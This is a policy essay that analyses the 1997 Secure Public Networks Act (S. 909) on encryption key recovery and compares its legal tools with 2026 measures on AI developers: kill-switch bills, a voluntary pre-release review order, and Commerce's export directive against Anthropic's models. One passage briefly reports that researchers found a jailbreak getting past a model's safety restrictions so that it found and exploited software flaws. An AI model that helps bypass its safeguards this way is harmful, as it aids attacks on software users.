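# The 1997 McCain–Kerrey Encryption Bill as a Precedent for Mandates on AI Developers

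## Key recovery and the history of the bill, 1993–2000

The Secure Public Networks Act (S. 909), or McCain–Kerrey bill, was a June 1997 proposal to promote domestic use of encryption whose keys the government could obtain with legal authority. One Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The bill is relevant to AI law because its sponsors tried to steer a fast-moving technology with government purchasing, export permission and liability protection, and lawmakers now consider the same tools, along with outright legal duties, when they write rules for AI developers.

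### Encryption, keys and certificates

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can turn it back into readable text, called plaintext. Computers store the key as a string of bits (0s and 1s), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper without the key can try them all, an attack called brute force. Other things also affect a system's strength, but in the disputes of the 1990s nearly everyone measured it by key length.

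*Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 1998), a Congressional Research Service brief for members of Congress, gives figures that show how key length affects the difficulty of breaking encryption. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student linked 250 computers and broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same machines would need about 26 years to break one. Yet an ad hoc group broke a 56-bit key in five months that same year by linking thousands of computers. People could already download 128-bit encryption software from the Internet. A 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key, far too many for anyone to make up the difference by adding machines.

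In older systems, the sender and receiver needed the same secret key and had to find a safe way to share it first. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this in 1976. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that each person has two linked keys. The public key is available to anyone and can only encrypt messages. Decrypting those messages requires the private key, which its owner keeps. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other securely.

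A customer who finds a public key labelled with a bank's name cannot tell whether it belongs to the bank or a thief. A certificate authority checks who owns a public key and issues a certificate, a digital statement that the key belongs to that owner. Online commerce between strangers depends on somebody doing this job.

Key recovery is an arrangement in which someone other than the user, called the key recovery agent, holds what is needed to decrypt the user's data. The agent might be a bank, a specialist firm or a department of the user's own company. Employers can have ordinary reasons to want this arrangement. In June 1997, for example, the Energy Department was telling employees who encrypted files to leave their passwords or keys in an agency depository in case the person who knew them became incapacitated, according to Nextgov's *Senate panel passes new bill requiring key-recovery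 technology*. But key recovery also helps the police, who can take a legal order to the agent and read the data without the user's cooperation or even knowledge.

Business and police uses of key recovery overlapped only partly. Police wanted access to both stored data and communications. Nunno found most parties agreed that businesses would buy key recovery for stored data without government pressure, but he was less sure about demand for it in communications. Businesses had less need for it there, because a caller whose encrypted call fails can call again, while a company that loses the key to its accounts loses the accounts.

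### From the Clipper chip to the 1996 export rule

The government's first attempt at key recovery was called key escrow, an older name for the same idea. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a microchip for encrypting telephone calls. According to a history by Kehl and colleagues, who wrote as opponents of such schemes, every chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy of each, split in two. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one half and the Treasury held the other, so that no agency could listen in alone. With lawful authorization, both would hand over their halves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied the encryption method and kept it secret.

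Buying Clipper phones was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many that the market would follow. NIST invited public comments, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable. The administration still adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the part that gave the police access. In July the administration agreed to work with industry on a voluntary system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys.

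Congress did impose one mandate in 1994, on telephone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires them to build their equipment so that the police can carry out lawful wiretaps. They must decrypt communications they encrypted themselves, but not those their customers encrypted.

The administration also relied on export controls. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home and import it freely. But for many years the State Department had refused general permission to export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and American-owned subsidiaries abroad. Most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, so the export limit also limited the strength of the encryption Americans could buy.

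On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered industry a trade, which a regulation of 30 December put into effect. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for up to two years, after a one-time government review, if they promised to develop a key recovery system in that time. Each licence ran for six months, and the government would not renew it if the company fell behind on that promise. Responsibility for commercial encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Officials also replaced the term "key escrow" in 1996 with "key recovery", which emphasised the problem of lost keys and was not associated with the government holding keys. By April 1998 the Commerce Department had approved about fifty applications from companies that filed plans to develop key recovery.

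Some members of Congress wanted to loosen export controls without getting anything in return. Senator Conrad Burns introduced the Promotion of Commerce On-Line in the Digital Era Act (Pro-CODE) with Senator Patrick Leahy on 2 May 1996, according to a chronology by W3C, the web standards body, and reintroduced it in February 1997 as S. 377. It would have banned mandatory key recovery and let companies report on an encryption product within thirty days after exporting it, whereas the existing rules required the same information before a licence could be granted. In the House, Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act (SAFE, H.R. 695) on 12 February 1997. It would also have banned mandatory key recovery, and it would have ended most export controls on encryption that was already generally available.

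### The bill in committee, June and July 1997

Senators John McCain, Bob Kerrey and Ernest Hollings introduced S. 909 on 16 June 1997 (Congressional Record, 1997), and it went to the Commerce Committee, which McCain chaired. The bill left private use of key recovery voluntary and offered benefits for using it. Before the committee met, Commerce Secretary William Daley wrote to McCain, urging the committee to approve S. 909 as "a sound basis" for legislation. He said that the administration strongly opposed Pro-CODE, the rival Senate bill.

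The committee took up the bill on 19 June, three days after its introduction, without having held a hearing on it. Burns offered a version of Pro-CODE as an amendment and lost, 8 votes to 12. The committee accepted an amendment from John Kerry of Massachusetts (the bill's co-sponsor was Bob Kerrey of Nebraska). Kerry's amendment provided for an Encryption Export Advisory Board, with four members from industry and four from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the White House, to recommend whether products stronger than 56 bits and without key recovery should qualify for export. The committee then ordered the bill reported by voice vote. Ordering a bill reported means sending it to the full Senate, normally with a written report, but the committee never filed the report for this bill.

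The Judiciary Committee had also asked to examine the bill. On 27 June, according to the Congressional Record, the majority leader, Trent Lott, told the Senate that he wanted to improve the bill before it came to the floor, and he asked Senator John Ashcroft to give it special attention in the Judiciary Committee.

That committee held its hearing on 9 July. Kerrey testified that he was willing to change the bill to meet some of the objections. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had the opposite concern to industry's. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, Freeh (1997) described the spread of "robust, virtually uncrackable encryption" as among the hardest problems facing law enforcement, and he had reservations about S. 909 because it would let Americans go on using strong encryption with or without key recovery. ProPublica's *Secure Public Networks Act* lists the hearing as the bill's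 latest major action.

### The push for a domestic mandate

In the last week of August, a different text with the same title began to circulate in Congress. Baker (1997), in *Summary Of Administration's Proposed Encryption Legislation*, compared it with the original. Stewart Baker was by then a lawyer in private practice, but he had defended the Clipper chip as the NSA's chief counsel, so he was unlikely to oppose the draft automatically. He found that it kept most of S. 909's later titles largely unchanged but replaced the section that prohibited mandatory third-party escrow with a new section 105.

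The reporter Declan McCullagh circulated the text of that section, from a draft dated 28 August, in *Mandatory key escrow bill text, backed by FBI* (McCullagh, 1997). The section would have made it unlawful from 1 January 1999 to manufacture, sell, distribute or import for the American market any product capable of encryption, unless the product had a feature allowing immediate decryption without the user's knowledge or cooperation. The maker could ship the product with the feature turned off and let the buyer decide whether to turn it on. Companies that offered encryption as part of a public network service did not have that option and had to be able to decrypt immediately on receiving a court order, warrant or certification. The draft protected users more than S. 909 in one respect. Baker noted that key recovery agents would release keys only on a court order or warrant, whereas S. 909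 had accepted a subpoena.

It is not entirely clear whose draft it was. Baker attributed it to the administration, and McCullagh described it as backed by the FBI. A spokeswoman for Gore called it "technical assistance" that Congress had requested.

Freeh publicly argued for such a rule on 3 September, before a Judiciary subcommittee. He said legislation should start by "requiring the manufacturers to have the feature available", and Congress could then take up the harder question of who would switch it on. McCullagh (1997), in *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*, reproduced that part of the transcript. Freeh also wanted Congress to consider requiring network providers to have some ability to decrypt immediately. McCullagh reported that Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had supported the Clipper chip, told the senators she still found key recovery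 attractive but would not support making it mandatory, because there was too little experience with it. The next day William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said Freeh had spoken for the FBI and not for the administration. Gore said on 9 September that the policy had not changed.

The idea got furthest in the House, where Goodlatte's SAFE bill, written to forbid compulsory key recovery, was passing through five committees. On 11 September the Intelligence Committee replaced the bill's text by voice vote in a closed session, as *House Committee Approves Unprecedented Domestic Crypto Restrictions* reported the same day. The new version, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), would have made it illegal after 31 January 2000 to make, distribute or import encryption products for use in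 the United States unless they gave authorized parties immediate access to plaintext. Anyone who sold a product without that capability would have faced up to five years in prison, but people could have kept using products they had bought before the deadline.

The Commerce Committee was due to vote that day on a similar amendment from Representatives Michael Oxley and Thomas Manton, but postponed the vote for two weeks after members asked for more time. On 24 September it rejected the amendment, 16 to 35, and adopted another, 40 to 11. The resulting text, in the House Commerce Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), kept the prohibition on mandatory key escrow, barred federal and state governments from making certificates conditional on handing over keys, and created a centre in the Justice Department to help police keep up with encryption. The House now had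 five versions of SAFE, at least two of which contradicted each other, and the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, never chose among them.

### Revision, lapse and the end of most export limits

On 4 March 1998 McCain and Kerrey announced changes to S. 909. Industry would have eight seats on the export board and the government would have four. The board would approve levels of encryption for export based on what was or soon would be available on the world market, but the president could veto its decisions on national security grounds. The government would need a court-ordered subpoena to obtain a key, whereas the original bill had allowed several other legal routes. The sponsors also dropped the dual registration of certificate authorities and key recovery agents. On the same day Gore wrote to Senator Tom Daschle that the administration wanted cooperation with industry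 and was not seeking to legislate domestic controls.

By the end of the month, a draft of the revised bill was circulating among government agencies and companies. Young (1998) reported in *S-909 Revised* that it drew heavily on the FBI's draft of the previous summer and that its sponsors meant to introduce it in May. They do not seem to have done so. Nunno's list of that Congress's encryption bills, updated in July, includes S. 909 but no successor from McCain or Kerrey. Reinsch had already said in April that the administration was not looking for a legislative solution. None of the seven bills on the list, including S. 909, became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (January 2001).

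McCain then nearly reversed his position. On 14 April 1999 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act* (1999). Its co-sponsors included Burns, whose amendment McCain's committee had voted down two years before. In his statement to the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), McCain said of the previous Congress's encryption proposals, which included his own, "None, however, emerged as a viable solution." The new bill prohibited mandatory government access to plaintext. It also prohibited the government from creating approvals or incentives for such access, which S. 909 had relied on entirely. The export title kept a trace of the old approach by listing "recoverable products" among those eligible for easier export, but it also listed products for online merchants and for many foreign governments. The Commerce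 Committee approved the bill on 23 June 1999, but it went no further. Neither did a new version of SAFE, despite 257 co-sponsors in the House.

By then the administration was dismantling the export limits on its own authority:

- In July 1998 it announced that banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries could receive strong encryption without key recovery.
- In September 1998 it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery, after one review, to users everywhere except seven countries that it classed as supporters of terrorism. This abandoned the bargain of 1996, three months before the two-year grace period was to run out.
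- In September 1999 it extended the policy to keys of any length, and the regulations followed on 14 January 2000. Retail products could go to any non-government user outside the seven countries without a licence. Source code that its authors published and charged no royalty for escaped the restrictions altogether.
- In July 2000 it opened exports of any strength to the governments of the European Union and eight other countries.

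Nunno (2000) observed in *Encryption Technology* that industry largely stopped pressing for a statute after the January regulations. Privacy groups kept asking for one because a later administration could reverse a regulation without going to Congress.

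## How the bill would have spread key recovery

The Secure Public Networks Act, as introduced, began with assurances that Americans could go on encrypting as they liked. Under section 101, anyone in the United States could use any encryption, with a key of any length, unless this or another law provided otherwise. Section 102 barred federal and state governments from making people deposit with a third party a key used only for communications between private persons within the country. Section 103 made private participation in the key system voluntary, and section 207 barred the federal government from mandating encryption standards for the private sector. Under section 401, nothing in the Act required people to use key recovery, a registered certificate authority or a registered key recovery agent for private communications within the country.

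These assurances had gaps. Section 102 did not cover keys for stored files, or keys also used to write to government offices or customers abroad. Section 207 excluded government systems and networks "created using Federal funds", and section 401 excluded everything in the title on government purchasing. The assurances were firmest for two Americans writing to each other over a privately funded network, with software they had paid for themselves.

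Most of the other provisions gave people reasons to choose key recovery anyway. When Kerrey presented an outline of the bill on 19 May, he told the Senate that the federal government, as the largest buyer of computer software and hardware, "can create important incentives", according to the Congressional Record. One item in his outline was headed "Incentive to Use Voluntary System".

### Federal money

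Title II covered government purchasing. It would have required a "qualified system of key recovery" in any encryption product the government bought for its own secure networks (section 202) and in the encryption of any network the government set up after enactment (section 204). The Commerce Secretary would have decided which systems qualified.

Two further sections would have affected people outside government. Anyone who bought an encryption product "directly with Federal funds" for use in a secure public network would have had to choose one with key recovery (section 203). The same rule would have applied to new encrypted networks established with federal funds (section 205). Only software makers that complied could have sold to the government, a very large customer, and they could have labeled their products as authorized for government use (section 206). A Senate staff member who had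 worked on the bill told Nextgov that the industry loved this part because "they see dollar signs".

Kerrey's outline covered all encryption software bought with federal funds for any purpose. *Bill of Goods* (McCullagh, 1997) reported on that outline and quoted David Farber of the University of Pennsylvania, who predicted "roaring screams on campus" because campus networks nearly always had some federal funding. The bill as introduced was narrower, but it still set no minimum share of federal funding below which a new network would be exempt.

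### Export permission

A software company could export a product with qualified key recovery at any key length after a single review, which the Commerce Department had to finish within ten working days (section 304). Without key recovery, this quick review was available only for products up to 56 bits (section 302). Stronger products needed an individual licence. The department had thirty working days to decide and had to consider whether buyers could already get comparable products in the destination country, but no court could review a refusal (section 307). Violating these export rules carried up to five years in prison (section 308).

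The bill was more generous to 56-bit products than the 1996 rule, because it set no end date and did not require companies to promise to develop key recovery. The president would also review the limit every year and raise it if he found similar products widely available from other countries (section 303). Senator Byron Dorgan complained, in the Congressional Record for 27 June, that the bill froze exports at a strength that amateurs had broken the day before the committee voted. "Froze" was too strong, given the annual review, but the president would decide whether foreign products were widely available.

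Section 306 was a bigger worry for exporters. It prohibited the export of any product, with or without key recovery, if the Commerce Secretary found evidence that someone would use it against national security, public safety or essential systems. Kerrey's outline had required "significant evidence", but the bill dropped the word "significant". Again, no court could review the decision. Kenneth Dam, a University of Chicago law professor who had chaired a study of encryption policy for the National Research Council (NRC), pointed out that foreign criminals and terrorists were likely to use whatever was on sale. The section could therefore block nearly every encryption export.

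### Certificates and liability

Section 405 reached furthest into domestic use. Registration with the Commerce Department was voluntary for certificate authorities, but a registered authority could certify a public key "that can be used for encryption" only if the key's owner met one of two conditions. The owner could store enough information with a registered key recovery agent for government authorities to recover the plaintext in good time, or make another arrangement with the same effect, approved by the Commerce Secretary under rules that the Attorney General had agreed to. An employee of a registered authority who intentionally issued a certificate in violation of the Act risked five years in prison (section 407).

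The condition would also have affected people other than the key's owner. If a shop made its key recoverable, investigators could read the orders that customers sent it, even though the customers had never agreed to key recovery and might not know about it.

Section 402 exempted keys used solely to prove identity or sign documents. Dam thought the distinction artificial, because nobody can confine a public key to one purpose once an authority has certified it. People could get a certificate for signing, then use the key to encrypt and avoid key recovery. If the government closed that loophole by demanding access to signing keys too, officials could forge the owner's signature undetected, and nobody could fully trust an electronic contract. The bill's wording supports his view, because Section 405 covered any key that "can be used" for encryption, while the exemption covered information "used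 solely" for signing. A key that could do both arguably fell under both rules.

Title V made registration attractive to the firms that would run the system. Any key recovery agent, registered or not, was safe from lawsuits and prosecution for handing information to the government in accordance with the Act (section 501). A registered agent or certificate authority that followed the rules also had a complete defence against damages claims other than those under a contract (section 502), so a customer whose key leaked from such an agent could sue for breach of contract but not for negligence. Customers also had a reason to choose a registered agent or authority, because that choice would count as evidence in their favour in any legal dispute over whether they had been careful enough (section 503). If a federal official knowingly took someone's recovery information without authority, the victim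 could claim damages from the government, but only if the information came from a registered agent or authority (section 107).

The law firm Steptoe concluded in *1997 Encryption Legislation* (1997) that agents and authorities could still operate without registering, though the incentives to register were significant. That is the natural reading of the bill, but a clause in section 407 makes it less clear. The clause would have made it a crime for "any person", not only a registered authority, to intentionally certify someone who did not meet the Act's requirements. A cautious lawyer might have warned an unregistered authority about this risk.

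### How the government would have obtained a key

Before an agency could demand key recovery information under section 106 of the bill, it needed legal authority from outside the bill to obtain the encrypted material, such as a warrant, a court order, a subpoena under federal or state law, or a certification by the Attorney General under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The agency would then serve the key recovery agent with a separate subpoena, in a uniform format set by the Attorney General, and the agent had to hand over the recovery information. Agencies could also do this for a foreign government, if American law allowed them to carry out its request.

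The duty applied to every agent, registered or not. The bill's definitions counted anyone who held their own recovery information as a key recovery agent (section 1005), so a company that kept its own spare keys would apparently have had the same duty as a bank holding keys for strangers. Section 110 prohibited agents from telling anyone about a request or a release unless a federal court ordered them to, so the owner of the key would not normally find out.

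How much protection this gave depended on the underlying authority. Dam objected that a subpoena generally requires a weaker showing than a search warrant. He understood Freeh, the FBI director, to have told the Judiciary Committee that investigators would need a court order like the one for a wiretap, and replied that the bill "certainly does not so state". Both were partly right. Investigators already needed a court order to intercept a telephone call, and section 106 did not change that. But if an ordinary subpoena was enough to get stored business records, it was also enough to get the key to them. Kerrey's outline had been stricter, allowing access only through a court order or a foreign intelligence certification, and the sponsors returned to something close to it in March 1998.

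Dam also feared that investigators who obtained a key for one message would use it to read others. The bill protected against this better than he acknowledged. Section 109 barred investigators from decrypting anything they lacked separate authority to read, and required them to destroy or return the recovery information afterwards unless another law required them to keep it. The Attorney General would periodically audit the subpoenas. But the bill had no equivalent of the wiretap law's requirement that investigators record and use only the conversations relevant to their case.

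### Penalties and the presidential waiver

Section 702 would have let the Commerce Secretary fine anyone up to $100,000 for each violation of the Act or its regulations, after a hearing and subject to court review. A key recovery agent that ignored a valid subpoena would have been a likely target. Section 104 would have made it a separate crime to knowingly use encryption to further an offence punishable by more than a year in prison, with a maximum sentence of five years for a first conviction and ten for a later one. Using encryption would not by itself have been probable cause to suspect anyone. Section 105 set a maximum sentence of five years for misusing recovery information, which applied to officials as well as to people who stole it.

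Section 901 let the president waive any provision, for everyone or for a particular person or organisation, if he found that this served national security or domestic safety. He had to report his reasons to Congress within fifteen days. Dam thought the mere existence of this power would make companies hesitate to develop encryption products. The power also weakened the assurances at the front of the bill, since the president could in principle waive section 102, the ban on compulsory deposit of keys. But a waiver would only have removed the ban, and he would have needed some other law to compel anyone to deposit keys.

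### A university with a federal grant

If the bill had passed, a private university might have used a federal grant to build an encrypted network between its laboratories. It might also have wanted certificates so that its staff could encrypt their mail and sign documents.

Because of the grant, section 205 requires the whole network to use key recovery, even if federal money covers only a tenth of the cost. The university can avoid this by turning down the grant and paying for everything itself, or by keeping the grant and leaving the network unencrypted. Section 205 does not apply to the university's older campus network. The bill does not settle whether section 102 still protects keys used only for private messages within the country. A professor might argue that it does, since section 102, unlike sections 207 and 401, has no exception for federal money. The government could answer that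 section 205 regulates which products the network uses, not where anyone deposits a key.

The university has more choice over certificates. It can run its own certificate authority without registering, and certify its staff without storing their keys, but it gives up the defence in section 502 and the evidence of reasonable care in section 503. It can instead register as both a certificate authority and a key recovery agent, which section 404 allows, and keep the keys on campus. If it receives a subpoena for a professor's key, it must hand over the key without telling the professor.

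Once an institution had bought key recovery software for its laboratories and trained people to run it, adding a second system without key recovery would cost more and carry less legal protection. Most administrators would probably settle for one system.

Wayner (1997), in *Encryption Bill Would Restrain Next Generation of the Internet*, reported that Kerrey thought the bill would cover Internet 2, a high-speed research network that 109 universities were building with partial federal funding. Gregory Jackson, an associate provost at the University of Chicago who sat on the project's steering committee, expected the bill to bring onerous record-keeping for little gain. He thought the project would rely entirely on private funding if it had to, since federal money covered only a small fraction of its cost. George Cybenko, a professor at Dartmouth, said he might use the network only for e-mail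 and web browsing.

Kerrey conceded that it was hard to say where a federally funded network ended. He told Wayner that the law would allow regular reviews through an Information Security Board, but under section 801 that board could only make recommendations. Wayner also quoted a narrower rule, limited to networks created "for transaction of government business". Those words are not in the bill as introduced. ProPublica's *S.909* records that the committee replaced the original text with a substitute, so they may come from there. Under the narrower wording, a research network would have had a good argument that it was exempt, whatever Kerrey intended.

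### Was it voluntary?

In his letter to McCain before the committee vote, Commerce Secretary Daley called key recovery "a market-driven technology approach" and praised the bill for explicitly recognising that key recovery could become a market-driven mechanism. The bill as introduced contains no such statement. Its main devices were purchasing rules, export permission and legal immunity, none of which a market would supply without government intervention. Dam asked why the administration wanted to promote key recovery through export controls and certificates if, as officials said, demand for it was already strong. Freeh's answer was that the market would not supply key recovery for calls and e-mail in transit. This is a coherent reason to intervene, but it contradicts the description of the policy as market-driven.

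The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked McCain to hold a hearing before the vote. It objected to a domestic key recovery system, to the liability rules for people who held others' keys, and to the assumption that foreign countries would adopt key recovery too. After the vote, its general counsel, John Scheibel, said the bill was "now forcing key recovery even in domestic uses of encryption" by tying key recovery to the certificates that electronic commerce needed. CCIA said earlier policy had targeted only exports, but that overlooks the Clipper chip.

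Scheibel's charge was wrong as a description of the law but more reasonable as a forecast. Section 401 left private parties free to use unregistered authorities, and the bill's outright duties fell on key recovery agents, who had to answer subpoenas, and exporters, who had to obtain permission. But if banks, merchants and courts came to treat registration as the mark of a trustworthy certificate, a business without such a certificate might struggle to find customers. Jonah Seiger of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made the same forecast to Nextgov. He said the bill was voluntary in that "no one is holding a gun to your head", but that the market would produce nothing else.

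Others expected the pressure to come through government purchasing. *Encryption Bill* (Lofgren, 1997), a statement by the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, reprinted a column in which Dan Gillmor of the *San Jose Mercury News* predicted that companies forced to build key recovery into the products they sold to the government would give in and build it into all their products. This was possible, but the bill did not require it, and section 209 directed the Commerce Secretary to consider making government systems work with products that had no key recovery.

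Nobody could test these forecasts, because the bill never took effect. Nunno, writing for Congress, kept to the legal position, describing the bill as one that "encourages but does not require" key recovery. In May 1998 a senator criticised the administration for backing approaches that would make domestic key escrow "a practical--though not legal--necessity", according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1998). The senator's phrase describes the critics' case against S. 909 more accurately than Scheibel's "forcing" does.

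Dam's main objection, which applied whether or not the bill was a mandate, was that too little was known about key recovery for the government to promote it. His NRC committee, which included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, had reported unanimously in May 1996. It advised the government to let Americans choose their own encryption, to allow 56-bit exports without a time limit, and to try key recovery in its own systems before promoting it to anyone else. In written comments for the record of the July 1997 hearing, Dam said that nothing since then had changed the committee's view. Nobody yet knew how often businesses needed to recover keys, whether customers would pay for the service, or how often the agents holding keys would release them to the wrong people. Nor did anyone know how much encryption hampered the police. The committee knew of no wiretap order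 that encryption had frustrated, whereas Freeh told the same hearing that the FBI had counted twelve cases of frustrated electronic surveillance in 1996, up from five in 1995.

Dam accepted that the 56-bit export rule could well fit his committee's advice, depending on the review, and he generally approved of the instruction to negotiate with other countries. He could also have cited sections 202 and 204, which applied to the government's own purchases and networks and would have given it the practical experience his committee wanted. The bill departed from the committee's advice by extending key recovery to grant recipients and certificate holders before the government had that experience.

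## AI proposals that use the same legal tools

S. 909 mostly attached conditions to things that companies wanted, such as export permission and government contracts. By December 2026, American officials had used both tools on AI companies, and several states and members of Congress had gone further, with mandates on private developers. Most of these measures apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them, and a common threshold is 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

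### Off switches and chip locations

The draft that the FBI backed in August 1997 would have required every new encryption product for the American market to include a means of decryption. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required an off switch for frontier models. The bill applied to developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. Copies outside its control were exempt, which mattered for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run them. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

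Two years later, on 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a similar proposal in the House, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also publicly supported a kill switch, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

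The developer would operate the off switch, so a government that wanted to stop a model would still need legal authority to order the developer to shut it down. Several newer bills would grant that authority.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would regulate companies that make and export advanced AI chips, but not AI developers, except perhaps as customers. The Commerce Department would have to require that export-controlled AI chips include a way to check their location before they go abroad, and exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Section 304 of S. 909 also tied export permission to a technical feature, but it was more lenient because it left other routes open to products without key recovery.

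### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to share powerful models with the government before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the framework, create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model".

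Under the order, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order also states that it does not authorize a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

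Some of this was already normal practice. OpenAI's proposal *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that developers had already worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. A company already doing this might have joined the new scheme without any pressure.

Developers did face pressure, however, most of it from outside the order. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to stop Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, from giving foreigners access to two models. On 26 June another developer previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI also negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Axios' *Inside the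 alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that the White House denied approving or disapproving that release, and that AI companies now needed to keep the government happy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive".

The advocacy group ARI (2026) went further in August and wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for federal AI legislation, so it had a reason to present the existing arrangement as arbitrary. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in December in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gave a similar account. It said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. It also reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the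 Director of National Intelligence, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which is about right. Critics said much the same of S. 909, but that bill spelled out its inducements, so a company could have worked out what it would gain by joining and lose by staying out. A developer in 2026 had to guess, mainly from the Anthropic case, how officials would treat a refusal.

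### The export directive against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models, or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreign persons living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

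The letter followed a complaint from another American company, which Axios identified as Amazon. Researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety restrictions, that reportedly let users find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

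The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, saying it was technically unable to block only foreign users at such short notice. The export limits of the 1990s also affected Americans, but Americans could still download strong encryption, whereas Anthropic's American customers lost access to both models.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules would otherwise allow. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

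Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about the risk that exports would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It had more doubts about using a rule on particular countries to require licences worldwide.

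It also doubted that using a model over the Internet counted as an export, because the customer only sends questions and receives answers while the model stays on the company's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

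On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), 18 days after issuing it. By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn it, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Companies have few other arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The court may also have little left to decide now that the directive has ended.

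Section 306 of S. 909 would have given the Commerce Secretary a similar power to block encryption exports, with no court review.

### Government purchasing

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also used the government's power as a customer, but to press a supplier to remove restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work and discourage other contractors from using its products.

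Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate statute. According to Just Security, the February designation led some people to suspect that the June export directive was also aimed at Anthropic in particular. Neither letter proves that, and Amazon's complaint offers another explanation.

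The purchasing rules in S. 909 would have cost a software maker only sales that involved federal money. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, so it was closer to a penalty than to an ordinary decision to buy elsewhere.

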